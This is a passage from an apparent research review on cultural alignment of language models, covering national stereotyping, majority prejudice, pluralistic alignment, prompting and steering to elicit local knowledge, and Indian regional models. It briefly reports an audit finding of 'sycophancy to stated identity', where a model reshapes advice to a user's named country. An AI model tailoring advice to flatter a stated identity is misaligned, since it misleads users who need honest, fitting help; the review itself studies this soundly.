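The first three views disagree about how to make a model fit a culture, while critics of the goal doubt that a model that fit would be good. If a developer collected enough local data to make a model answer every survey question exactly as Jordanians do, a Jordanian Christian, a Palestinian refugee in Amman and a daughter who disagrees with her father about marriage might all be worse off.

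Some objections apply only to a crude version of the goal, in which a model copies a country's average opinion, and better data or a better choice of group would answer them. Other objections would apply even to a model that perfectly matched a well-chosen community, and these matter more for deciding what to build.

### Countries are not cultures

Many tests treat each country as a single culture, which AlKhamissi and colleagues say hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. SeaExam even puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture", which leaves out Arabic speakers who live elsewhere. A developer who relied on such tests could treat a Kurd in Iraq or a Tamil in Singapore as a faulty example of the majority.

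The deeper worry is essentialism, the belief that a culture has a fixed core that all its members share. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, warns against this and against the opposite mistake of treating AI as if it came from no particular place. It cites the critic Raymond Williams, who wanted people to speak of cultures in the plural within nations as well as between them. Orlowski and colleagues add that collecting culture as a checklist of facts turns it into static stereotypes. Collecting more data of the same kind would add detail to the stereotypes without correcting them.

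Researchers need some stand-in for a culture, however, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* defends surveys, prompt languages and personas as "partial windows" onto one. A country is a decent guide to laws, prices and public holidays. For religion or family life, developers could use smaller or overlapping groups, and anthropologists can use cultural consensus theory to check whether a group shares one set of answers. The objection is therefore mainly to choosing groups carelessly. But smaller groups have dissenters too, so going from "Indians" to "Tamil Hindus" reduces the error without removing it.

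### When the majority is prejudiced

Matching a culture more closely can also make a model worse. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that people's preferences often harm their own societies, even when those preferences are coherent and locally legitimate. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. Kazeev and Phan see no neutral position between accommodating such views, as a locally faithful model would have to, and overriding the majority.

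Some of their figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting a job through connections is common, but they may say so because they resent it. The answers on bribery are better evidence, since fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable.

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) looked for this conflict in models. They put World Values Survey questions to five older models without naming a country. Three models then voted on whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. The researchers checked 150 of the verdicts on the Universal Declaration and found that 91% were right.

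| Answers judged to violate a charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| South-East Asian declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

BLOOM and Qwen were the least Western in their values, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the risk of discriminatory answers rises as models represent more cultures. But the increase they report, 2 to 4 points more violations, holds only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which they call the most Western of the five models, did about as badly as Qwen on the Universal Declaration and slightly worse than BLOOM on all three regional charters. GPT-4 may have had fewer violations simply because it was a better model.

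Some of the answers counted as violations were factual claims rather than opinions. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running for office, GPT-4 and BLOOM chose "fairly often", and the judges counted this against political rights. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a general trade-off. Some answers were ugly, though. For example, Llama 3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

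The usual reply is that AI systems should match a culture only within limits. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence about what an AI system should do, but not as the final standard, and calls for a procedure that separates legitimate differences from preventable harm. The regional charters suggest that such limits needn't be purely Western. Collective rights get more emphasis in Africa, and state sovereignty gets more in the Arab and South-East Asian documents, but all the charters commit to dignity and equality.

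Kazeev and Phan propose a different limit, a fixed "floor" for every model everywhere. The model should aim to be competent, and must stay accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, it can freely adapt its manner, language and assumptions about context, such as which country's law applies to a contract. It can also adapt its advice where values reasonably differ, such as on individual freedom and duty to family. But it can't help someone arrange a bribe, even where bribery is normal.

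One could object that this floor is itself a product of the European Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan concede that they defend it from within a tradition, but answer that each requirement can be checked against something other than popular opinion. For example, accuracy can be checked against facts, and competence against results.

A more serious problem is that the floor doesn't clearly exclude all of their own examples. Accuracy would stop a model from calling homosexuality a disease, and competence would count against hitting children because it harms them. But a model could be accurate, honest and competent while helping a landlord sort tenants by caste wherever the law allowed it. To rule that out, the floor would have to include equality, which is a disputed value rather than a fact a developer can look up.

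Any version of cultural alignment seems to need some limits. Aligning with a smaller group wouldn't remove that need, because a village can treat its dissenters as harshly as a country can.

### Advice for a person

People who ask for advice may not want to hear what others in their country would do. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) gives the example of someone who values honesty and asks whether to correct a coworker in public, in a place where custom favours indirect feedback. The researchers built a large set of such conflicts from two collections of cultural norms. In one conflict, a dinner guest in India can wait for the host or start eating while the food is hot. GPT-4o wrote the personal preferences, and six mostly small models chose between custom and preference.

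Mistral almost always chose custom, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. Llama allowed personal preferences most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. Country affected the choices more than age or gender did. The models allowed preferences more readily in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and enforced custom more in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. An assistant that behaved this way would give an Indian user less freedom than an American with the same wish.

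Borah and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct. They also asked people in five countries to judge the scenarios, and participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own culture. Perhaps people know how much room for judgement their own culture allows, but assume that other cultures follow fixed rules. The models could match the majority's choice but not the spread or uncertainty of people's answers, for which the best correlation was 0.24.

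Stating a country can also change advice a great deal. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, a 2026 audit of three models, found that naming the user's country made advice more collectivist, meaning that it gave more weight to family and group, by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. One model followed the stated country whatever language the user wrote in, which the audit calls "sycophancy to stated identity". The audit goes beyond the survey experiments described earlier by testing advice, but it doesn't show that the changed advice suited anyone better. Giving more weight to family may not suit someone who consults a chatbot because their family's advice didn't help.

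Supporters of cultural alignment can reply that good help depends partly on culture. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) reports preliminary evidence that people draw on their own culture's ideas when they imagine an ideal AI. Despite their doubts, Kazeev and Phan call career advice incompetent if it assumes that everyone is an individualist.

Users also complain about poor cultural fit. In the survey of 81 people mentioned earlier, 63% said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once, according to Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026). The respondents were volunteers, and half worked in technology or engineering, so the percentage is weak evidence about users in general. Their examples are more informative. An Egyptian asked what an average wedding costs and got figures unrelated to Egypt, and a German complained about mistakes with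 formality.

Those users wanted answers that took account of their circumstances, which a model can give without adopting their compatriots' opinions. It can mention what most Jordanians think about a quarrel between brothers where that is relevant, and leave the decision to the user. The objection from individual choice therefore applies to any version of the goal that requires a model to follow a culture's views, but not to one that has it present those views as information.

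### Who speaks for a culture?

If a model should reflect a culture, somebody has to decide what that culture values, and governments are well placed to claim that role. Kazeev and Phan report that some governments require models to endorse particular claims. Developers then have to obey or leave the market, and both have happened. A government can present such a rule as protecting national values, and a company that has promised to respect local values will find it awkward to refuse.

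Kazeev and Phan distinguish government orders to omit information from orders to say something false. Democracies also order omissions. The European Union's "right to be forgotten", for instance, lets people have certain search results about themselves removed. Kazeev and Phan think developers should interpret such orders as narrowly as the law allows and tell users when one has affected an answer. If the law forbids telling users, developers should publish a general description of the restrictions in each country. When a government demands a falsehood, the model can decline to discuss the subject. If the law forbids that too, an honest developer's only option is to withdraw from the country.

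There is still a case for giving governments a say. The article in Communications of the ACM points out that many poorer countries have little influence over AI rules made elsewhere, and that large technology companies have refused regulatory requests from African countries. Without government involvement, foreign companies would decide what counts as respectful in Kampala or Dakar.

A better safeguard is to keep the government's position separate from the population's. A model that represented the real range of opinion in a country would have to include the government's critics. But however carefully developers define the culture, surveys can't fully capture that range, because people who fear the authorities may not answer truthfully.

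### Values that change with use

Cultures also change, so a model that matches old survey answers will become outdated. The seventh round of the World Values Survey, for example, contains interviews from 2017 to 2022. Developers can fix this with newer data, at some expense.

Changes that AI itself causes are harder to deal with. Cohere warns that users may gradually adapt to recommendations rooted in dominant cultures and lose touch with their own. Suppose a model's answers average 6 on a ten-point scale and a population's average 4. If the model's influence moves the population's average to 5, the gap halves although the model hasn't changed. A developer who tracked only the gap would record this as better alignment. Cohere's survey measured only people's fears of such an effect, so it doesn't show that the effect occurs.

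Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, respond by treating alignment as a two-way process. Developers would find out which values matter to people in a particular use, such as therapy or teaching, and let users shape how the system interacts with them. They cite research in which attitudes to AI depended heavily on its purpose, which a general survey of values would miss. For instance, some marginalised communities showed unexpected trust in medical AI, while countries differed sharply over military AI.

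They also ran a case study with GPT-4o. They took 72 opinion questions with two possible answers each and told the model to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. It answered in three ways:

- by picking an option and giving only its number;
- by reasoning first and then answering;
- by writing or speaking freely in ten situations, such as an editorial, a social media post or a radio interview.

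GPT-4 then classified each longer answer by the side it took. The similarity score is 1 when the answers have the same distribution as the real population's.

| Similarity to the population | Option only | Reasoning first | Free response | Free responses with no clear side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
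| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Picking an option gave the lowest similarity in all four countries, but the differences are small and the margins of error overlap. The last column shows a clearer difference. When GPT-4o could write freely, about a third of its answers took no clear side, compared with fewer than 2% when it only picked an option. Bravansky and colleagues left these answers out of the similarity scores, so the third column covers only answers that took a clear side.

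The study supports the claim that the form of a question affects measured alignment. It offers much less support for the two-way process, because no real users took part and nobody shaped the system's behaviour during a conversation. Bravansky and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one model and one task. Their proposal also has a gap on rights, because users could shape a system towards prejudice as easily as towards courtesy.

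### Three kinds of pluralism

Another alternative drops the idea that a model should match one set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could serve people who disagree. In an invented population, for example, 70% might think that a widowed mother should move in with her son and 30% that she should keep her own home.

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer, so the user hears the case for both. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable.
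- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully follows whichever outlook the user or developer names.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as the population does, so 70% of replies favour moving in and 30% favour staying.

Cultural prompting is of the steerable kind, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and so is adapting a model to an individual. It suits people who know which outlook they want. Its main risk is the stereotyping described above, because a broad label such as "Indian" hides the differences among the people it covers.

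Distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a population does, is useful for simulating that population, such as when trying out a survey. It works badly for advice, because each user sees only one reply and may get a minority's answer by chance. The model also repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and a general chatbot has no obvious population to copy.

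For contested moral questions, Overton pluralism seems the most promising of the three, since it informs users without assigning them an opinion. But developers have to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they include too many, the model gives weak claims the same standing as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it, though developers may add restrictions. A widespread prejudice could meet the second criterion, so this approach needs limits too.

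Ordinary post-training may make models less pluralistic. Sorensen and colleagues compared survey respondents' answers with those of several models before and after post-training. Nearly every model's answers moved further from the human answers and became less varied. On a scale where 0 means the two sets of answers have the same distribution, the distance for Japan rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Google's Gemma and from 0.40 to 0.55 for the larger of two Llama 2 models. These models are now old, but the result fits Zhang and colleagues' later finding that models tend to offer several versions of the same secular reply.

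Instead of matching a model to a culture, developers can train it to give a variety of perspectives. One earlier system used models of different communities and needed another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce the different perspectives by itself.

### What people told Google

Few of these arguments rest on what the public wants. The broadest attempt to find out is a Google survey by van Liemt and colleagues, published in March 2026, which covered 13 countries. The researchers asked how generative AI should depict cultures, in pictures as well as words, but not whether a chatbot should share its users' values, so the survey can't settle the main dispute.

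When people chose the identities that mattered most to their culture, religion or tradition came ahead of nationality in 12 of the 13 countries. This counts against using the country as the only unit. However, "religion or tradition" is a loose category, since a devout Muslim and an atheist who enjoys Christmas traditions could both choose it.

The survey also asked whether AI should never represent some aspects of the respondent's culture. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, and between 21% and 36% weren't sure. Those who said yes were a minority in every country, though Van Liemt and colleagues call the result a "significant global consensus". Religion came up in every country. A Nigerian respondent named prayers, and a Cameroonian named ancestral libations. A Brazilian objected to commercial images of samba and Carnival without their context, which is more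 a complaint about how AI depicts them than a request that it not depict them.

Respondents were also asked whether a system that is unsure how to depict something should add a disclaimer, offer several versions, or refuse. The paper gives no figures for these answers. It reports only that people considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result, which is a reason not to guess but doesn't show whether they would prefer a disclaimer or a refusal.

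The samples are uneven. Cameroon had only 56 respondents. Everyone in the Nigerian sample was under 35, more than half of the Americans were under 25, and two-thirds of the Indonesians were between 35 and 44. Respondents in India and Nigeria answered in English. Comparisons between countries may therefore partly reflect age and education. Van Liemt and colleagues also warn that national averages can erase minorities and create new stereotypes.

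They nevertheless recommend "cultural configuration files", which would make a model more or less likely to refuse a request depending on the user's location. Such a file could keep sacred rituals out of generated images, but it would apply to everyone in the country, including the majority who hadn't asked for a ban. One Indonesian respondent thought massacres were better left unshown, and some Americans wanted AI to avoid the subject of slavery, but a government that wanted its citizens to forget a massacre could ask for the same setting.

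## Is cultural knowledge missing from models or present but unused?

When a model gives an Egyptian the wrong price for a wedding, it may never have learned what Egyptian weddings cost, or it may have learned it and failed to use it. The user sees the same wrong answer in both cases, but the remedies differ. A better instruction or more time to reason could bring out existing knowledge with little effort, but no instruction will help if the model lacks the knowledge, and someone then has to supply it through training or search.

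Much of the disagreement between supporters of prompting and supporters of new training data is about whether models lack cultural knowledge or have it but don't use it. Experiments so far suggest that each side is right about a different kind of knowledge.

### Naming the place

When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. The model had the knowledge, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

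In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They asked seven models questions such as which of two first names is more likely "here", with one American answer and one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh. They asked each question in the local language without mentioning a country, and in English after the sentence "I live in Turkey" or its equivalent. For most models and languages, the share of locally correct answers was more than 10 percentage points higher with the second version. The largest increase was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller increases, with 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 35 for the 9-billion-parameter version.

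The two versions differ in language as well as in whether they name the country, so poor Bengali could explain part of the gap, but it probably isn't the main cause. When the researchers put one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the local-language question, the gap shrank sharply for every model.

However, most of these questions were easy. A model that reads "I live in Turkey" can score well just by rejecting the American option. Another model, o1-preview, wrote one of the four question sets, so that set is unlikely to contain much that no model knows. The experiment shows that models have common knowledge about these countries that they don't use by default, but not how far that knowledge extends.

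Naming the country also had drawbacks. The researchers had models write 30 short stories for each of 24 prompts. When the prompt named a country, the stories resembled one another more, and an AI judge found them more stereotypical.

### Which language brings out more?

If a model has learned about a culture mainly from text in the local language, asking in that language might elicit more of what it knows than asking in English. The evidence conflicts. In *CulturALL* (2026), models scored 44.5% on questions in the original languages and 36.4% on English translations of them. But *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) found that models express everyday cultural knowledge best in English, even when it concerns local cultures.

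Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, also found an advantage for English. They had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about, for example, a person from China having dinner, and measured what share of the dishes, books or songs mentioned came from that country. English prompts that named the country raised this share the most for nearly all countries and models. However, the measure rewards clichés, since a model that has every Chinese diner order Peking duck gets a full score. Prompts in the country's own language produced slightly more variety on average.

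Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, offer an explanation for the conflict. A model may have better access to local knowledge in the local language but understand that language less well, and a test score combines the two effects. To separate them, they gave about 80 models two kinds of multiple-choice question, in English and in 13 other languages. The general questions needed no local knowledge, so a difference between languages there should reflect language skill alone. The local questions came from regional exams and similar sources. The researchers then subtracted one difference from the other:

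knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

The scores are estimates of ability that allow for how hard each question is. The chance of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On general questions, models did worse in the local language by an average of 0.79 in log-odds, enough to turn a 60% chance of a right answer into about 40%. For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the least digital text, the difference was −1.22 on general questions but only −0.27 on local ones. Correcting for the general handicap gives a knowledge gap of −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95 in favour of the local language. Across all combinations of model and language, the gap favoured the local language in 98% of cases. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have the smallest handicap outside English, did better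 in the local language on most local questions even without this correction.

I think translation could account for some of the knowledge gap. The general questions come from a test first written in English, while the local ones were written in the local language and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the local ones, and both effects widen the gap. Native speakers removed poor translations of the local questions, which should limit the problem. The researchers also excluded every model that scored 35% or less on any set, and those models are the most likely to lack the knowledge altogether.

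A strong model will probably answer a local question better when the user asks in the local language, provided that language is well documented. If the model is weaker or the language has little text, English may still work better.

### Asking in several languages at once

Multilingual prompting avoids having to choose one language by putting the same request to the model in several. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks in English for singers to follow. A program prepares versions of the request in English, Chinese and Japanese, each telling the model that it is an assistant who speaks that language. The model answers each version separately, and the program translates the answers into English and combines them. The English version produced Taylor Swift, Billie Eilish and Beyoncé, and the Chinese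 version added Jay Chou and Faye Wong.

The method is mainly meant to increase variety, but it can also reduce the share of made-up names. For each of several kinds of prompt, Wang and colleagues took 105 Chinese names that models had offered as members of various professions and had people check on Google and Wikipedia whether each person existed and did that job. When the prompt told the model that it spoke Chinese, 27% of the names were made up if the prompt was in English and 12% if it was in Chinese. When the prompt described a Chinese persona more fully, the figures were 19% in English and 8% in Chinese.

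So the benefit came from matching the language to the culture. This test covered only Chinese, which has vast amounts of online text, and the result may not carry over to less documented traditions. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) asked models to retell stories from Indian oral traditions and found that the retellings were less faithful to one narrow tradition when the prompt was in the regional language than when it was in English. A model can't draw on regional-language text about a tradition if hardly any has been written.

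### Training a model on its own answers

A developer can also try to make the improvement permanent. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, start from the idea that a model's better answer in one language can teach it to answer in another. They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The model writes questions about local customs, using existing collections of statements about cultures as a starting point. Google Translate puts each English question into the local language.
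2. The model answers each question several times in both languages.
3. A program measures how similar the answers within each language are to one another.
4. The language with the more consistent answers counts as the stronger one for that question, and the answer most similar to the others becomes the reference.
5. Google Translate puts the reference into the weaker language. The model compares it with one of its own weaker answers and writes a critique.
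6. The researchers train the model on the question, the weaker answer, the critique and the reference.

With N answers in a language, the consistency score in step 3 is the average similarity over all pairs:

C = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ similarity(answer i, answer j)

In a made-up example, three Korean answers to a question about a holiday dish have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so C is 0.8. The English answers name three different dishes, and their C is 0.4. The method therefore takes the most typical Korean answer and teaches the model to give it in English.

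The final training set contained 5,007 cultural examples and 1,668 general ones. The researchers tested the trained model on BLEnD, the test of everyday cultural knowledge.

| BLEnD score, before → after | Questions in English | Questions in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 52.7 → 61.6 | 62.9 → 72.3 |
| South Korea | 52.0 → 59.4 | 53.7 → 52.2 |
| Nigeria (Hausa) | 35.4 → 38.9 | 24.6 → 21.3 |
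| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 40.7 → 44.7 | 4.2 → 1.7 |
| All 16 regions | 53.6 → 58.9 | 45.7 → 45.9 |

English answers improved for every region. The reference answers came from the model itself, so it must already have had much of the knowledge behind this gain, although the outside statements may have put some facts into the questions. Choosing references at random instead of by consistency raised the English score to only 55.9, so more than half of the gain depended on choosing the more consistent answer.

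The gain mostly went to people who write in English. The local-language average includes Britain and the United States, where the local language is English. Without those two countries, the average fell slightly, from 40.7 to 40.5. Soegeng and colleagues blame the losses in Hausa and Assamese on a shortage of training examples. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and the method would then train it on that mistake.

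*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to values. Llama 3 8B wrote about 13,000 questions modelled on the World Values Survey. It answered each one first with no culture named and then as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept the answers that changed when the prompt named a country and trained the model on them. The model's average score rose from 66.2 to 67.3, on a scale where 100 means always picking each country's most common answer.

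That is a small gain for the effort. The untrained model scored 67.5 when prompted to consider how the country's culture relates to others. Training on answers from that prompt led to a slightly higher score of 68.0.

Another comparison in the same study suggests that some knowledge was missing from the model. Putting five real survey answers from the target country into the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 7 points for Thailand and 8 for Bolivia, while training the model on its own answers had added less than 1 and about 2. But adding real answers lowered the score for the United States by 5 points.

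### Steering a model from the inside

Prompts and training both work through text, while steering changes a model's internal activity as it writes. Each layer of a model turns the text into a long list of numbers. To find a direction for Turkey, Veselovsky and colleagues recorded these numbers for prompts that included "I live in Turkey" and for the same prompts without it. The average difference between the two sets is the direction, v. They then added a multiple of it to the numbers at one layer, h, whenever the model produced a new word:

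h′ = h + αv

A larger α pushes the model further towards Turkish answers, and a negative one pushes it towards American answers. In Gemma 2 9B, steering raised the share of locally correct answers about cities from 43% to 80%, while naming the country raised it to 100%. On CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge, steering raised the share only from 75% to 77%, while naming the country raised it to 86%. Stories written with steering were more varied than those from prompts that named the country.

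A direction calculated only from questions about first names also improved answers to other kinds of question. An average of the directions for other countries, which used no prompts about Turkey, raised the share of locally correct answers for Turkey from 56% to 68%. Part of this gain may have come from steering away from American answers, but the improvement was similar when the options came from several cultures. This is good evidence that the model had the facts but lacked a signal to use them.

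*YaPO* (2026) learns the direction through training instead of averaging. It found the same gap between named and implied cultures in fifteen cultural contexts and reports that its method consistently closes it. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) applies steering to values, using pairs of opposite responses to the same dilemma. Steering is available to developers but not to users of a commercial chatbot, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

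### Stored facts that a model can't recall

None of these methods shows directly whether a model contains a particular fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) comes close with a test of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to that fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right. To test whether the model could recall the fact without the passage, they asked four questions, all of which it had to pass. Two followed the order of the original text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

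GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they couldn't reason before answering, the strongest models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the pages, close to the 99.5% from the most visited fifth. But it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, and far fewer of those they hadn't stored.

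If cultural facts behave the same way, some of what looks like ignorance in the strongest models is poor recall, and longer reasoning would help. But the facts tested were all on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training. Even a rarely visited Wikipedia page gives a model more to learn from than a custom nobody has described online.

### Where the knowledge really is missing

Small models do lack facts. In the same study, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had not stored 23% of the Wikipedia facts, and the 1-billion version had not stored 85%. No prompt can make up for missing facts, which matters to anyone who wants to run a model on a phone or a cheap local server.

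*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) found that 30 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did well on history and geography and poorly on music, films and celebrities. All 30 gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives at a market. In a small comparison, people did gradually worse as questions on a topic got harder, while models did about equally badly on easy and hard questions about topics outside their knowledge.

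This result looks more like missing knowledge than poor recall. The questions were multiple choice, and in Calderon and colleagues' tests, seeing the options helped models recognise answers they couldn't produce. But the models answered without reasoning first, and their small size makes missing facts more likely. The test also mostly covers popular culture in European languages, so it provides little evidence about customs elsewhere.

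Models probably lack some rare local facts because their training data seldom cover them. Sahu and colleagues point out that places rarely mentioned in the data are often described in languages that are also rare there, which makes them doubly hard to learn about. Web search doesn't reliably fill these gaps. In *MSQA*, it helped only some of the models. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models often give fluent but made-up answers to questions about rare topics, so users may not notice the gaps.

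In some languages, models write too poorly to convey any cultural knowledge they may have. Zhao and colleagues had to leave out Hausa and Yoruba because the open-weight models' text in those languages was so poor, and often unrelated to the request.

### Which kinds of knowledge can be drawn out?

Prompts and steering can draw out widely documented knowledge, such as common names, cities, well-known foods and famous people. They can also draw out some broad values. For example, GPT-4o came close to Jordanians' survey answers. Supporters of prompting are largely right about this kind of knowledge, although the answers may be stereotyped.

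Rare but well-documented facts are an intermediate case. The strongest models have probably stored many of them but need time to reason, or a question close to the original text, to recall them. Small models often need to be given the facts. Prompting is least likely to retrieve facts that exist only in obscure local sources or only in speech. People will have to record these facts, and developers will have to add them to training data or make them searchable.

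It is harder to tell whether a model lacks knowledge of how to behave or has it but doesn't use it. The Persian models described earlier could state customs that they failed to apply, so adding facts might not have helped them. GPT-4o handled taarof much better in Persian than in English, which suggests that it had learned some of the practice but didn't use it when prompted in English.

An experiment could separate these cases by extending Calderon and colleagues' method to culture. It would need a model with searchable training text, such as OLMo 3, whose training data Mosolova and Seddah searched to see how often their topics occur. Local people would choose customs that are common, rare or absent in that text, and add a few invented ones to show how often the model guesses. Researchers would then:

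1. test whether the model can complete a local-language passage about each custom;
2. ask about the custom in both languages, with the place named, with time to reason and with steering;
3. describe a situation in which the custom applies and ask what to do;
4. train a copy of the model on short explanations of the real customs and repeat the tests.

A model that completes the passage but fails the questions has the knowledge but fails to recall it. If it fails everything and the trained copy succeeds, the knowledge was probably missing. If both copies can state the custom but still accept the free taxi ride, they have trouble applying it, and the next step would be to try examples of people using the custom in different situations.

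## Do locally built models reflect local culture better?

Many countries now have regional models, which are language models that developers build or adapt for one country or language area, often with state backing. Supporters hope that local engineers, local data and local control will give these models local values. A few examples:

- Jais, an Arabic model from the United Arab Emirates, dates from 2023. Its developers present it as a way to preserve Arabic culture.
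- Nanda, a Hindi model from 2025, is meant to "usher in a culturally-aware AI era" for Hindi speakers.
- SEA-LION, from Singapore, covers the languages of South-East Asia.
- Sarvam in India and Sakana in Japan began with smaller models and are now working on much larger national ones.

*It's time to teach AI* (2026), an editorial in the Emirati newspaper The National, expresses the hope that locally built models will reflect local culture better. It complains that people see much of the world through English and "western cultural assumptions", and credits work on Arabic in the Emirates with making the internet more representative.

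The values map gives some reason for doubt, since Chinese models fell in the same half as American ones. But a regional model might still know more about local life or be more useful to local people.

### Six Indian models against six global ones

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested this in India. They took six models made for Indian languages (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) and compared them with GPT-4o and five global models of similar size to the Indian ones. They used four sets of questions:

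- the ten questions behind the values map, which each model answered 100 times;
- 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international opinion surveys on which Indians and Americans clearly differ;
- 66 factual questions about customs, 46 on India and 20 on the United States, which local people had checked;
- short scenarios about etiquette in the two countries, drawn from interviews with people who live there.

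No model landed in the traditional, survival-oriented quarter of the map, where India is. When given a plain prompt, all six Indian models landed farther from India than the United States is, so an average American's answers would have been a better guide to an average Indian's than the answers of any of these models.

Prompting helped the Indian models less than the global ones. An instruction to answer as an average person in India moved the global models about 20% closer to India but the Indian models only 6%. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer, but mainly by moving them towards the United States, which lies in roughly the same direction. The comparison with an average American holds for all six models only with the plain prompt. With some prompts, Sarvam-M got closer to India than the United States is, but even then it was further from India than Mistral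 3.1, the French model it is based on.

For the Pew questions, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how far each model leaned towards one country:

lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US)

A lean of 1 means the model answers just like Indians, −1 means it answers just like Americans, and 0 means it is equally close to both. Suppose the two countries have a similarity of 0.5 on some question, and the model's similarity is 0.5 to India and 0.6 to the United States. The lean is then (0.5 − 0.6)/0.5, or −0.2.

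Sarvam-M leaned towards American opinion, with an average of about −0.22. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned that way, while the other three Indian models were close to neutral. Changing the prompt moved the average lean by 0.06 at most. In Hindi, Aryabhatta and Gajendra leaned towards India, but only by 0.07 and 0.04.

One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In the survey, 53% of Indians and 17% of Americans said it would be somewhat or very good. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, so its answer was more negative than the Americans' answers. A developer might well prefer that answer, so a poor match with Indian opinion isn't always a fault, but getting Indian customs wrong is harder to defend.

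### Facts, manners and the salt

Four of the Indian models were built from global models, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare each with a version of the global model it was built from. The table shows the share of factual questions each model answered correctly.

| Global parent → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
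| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

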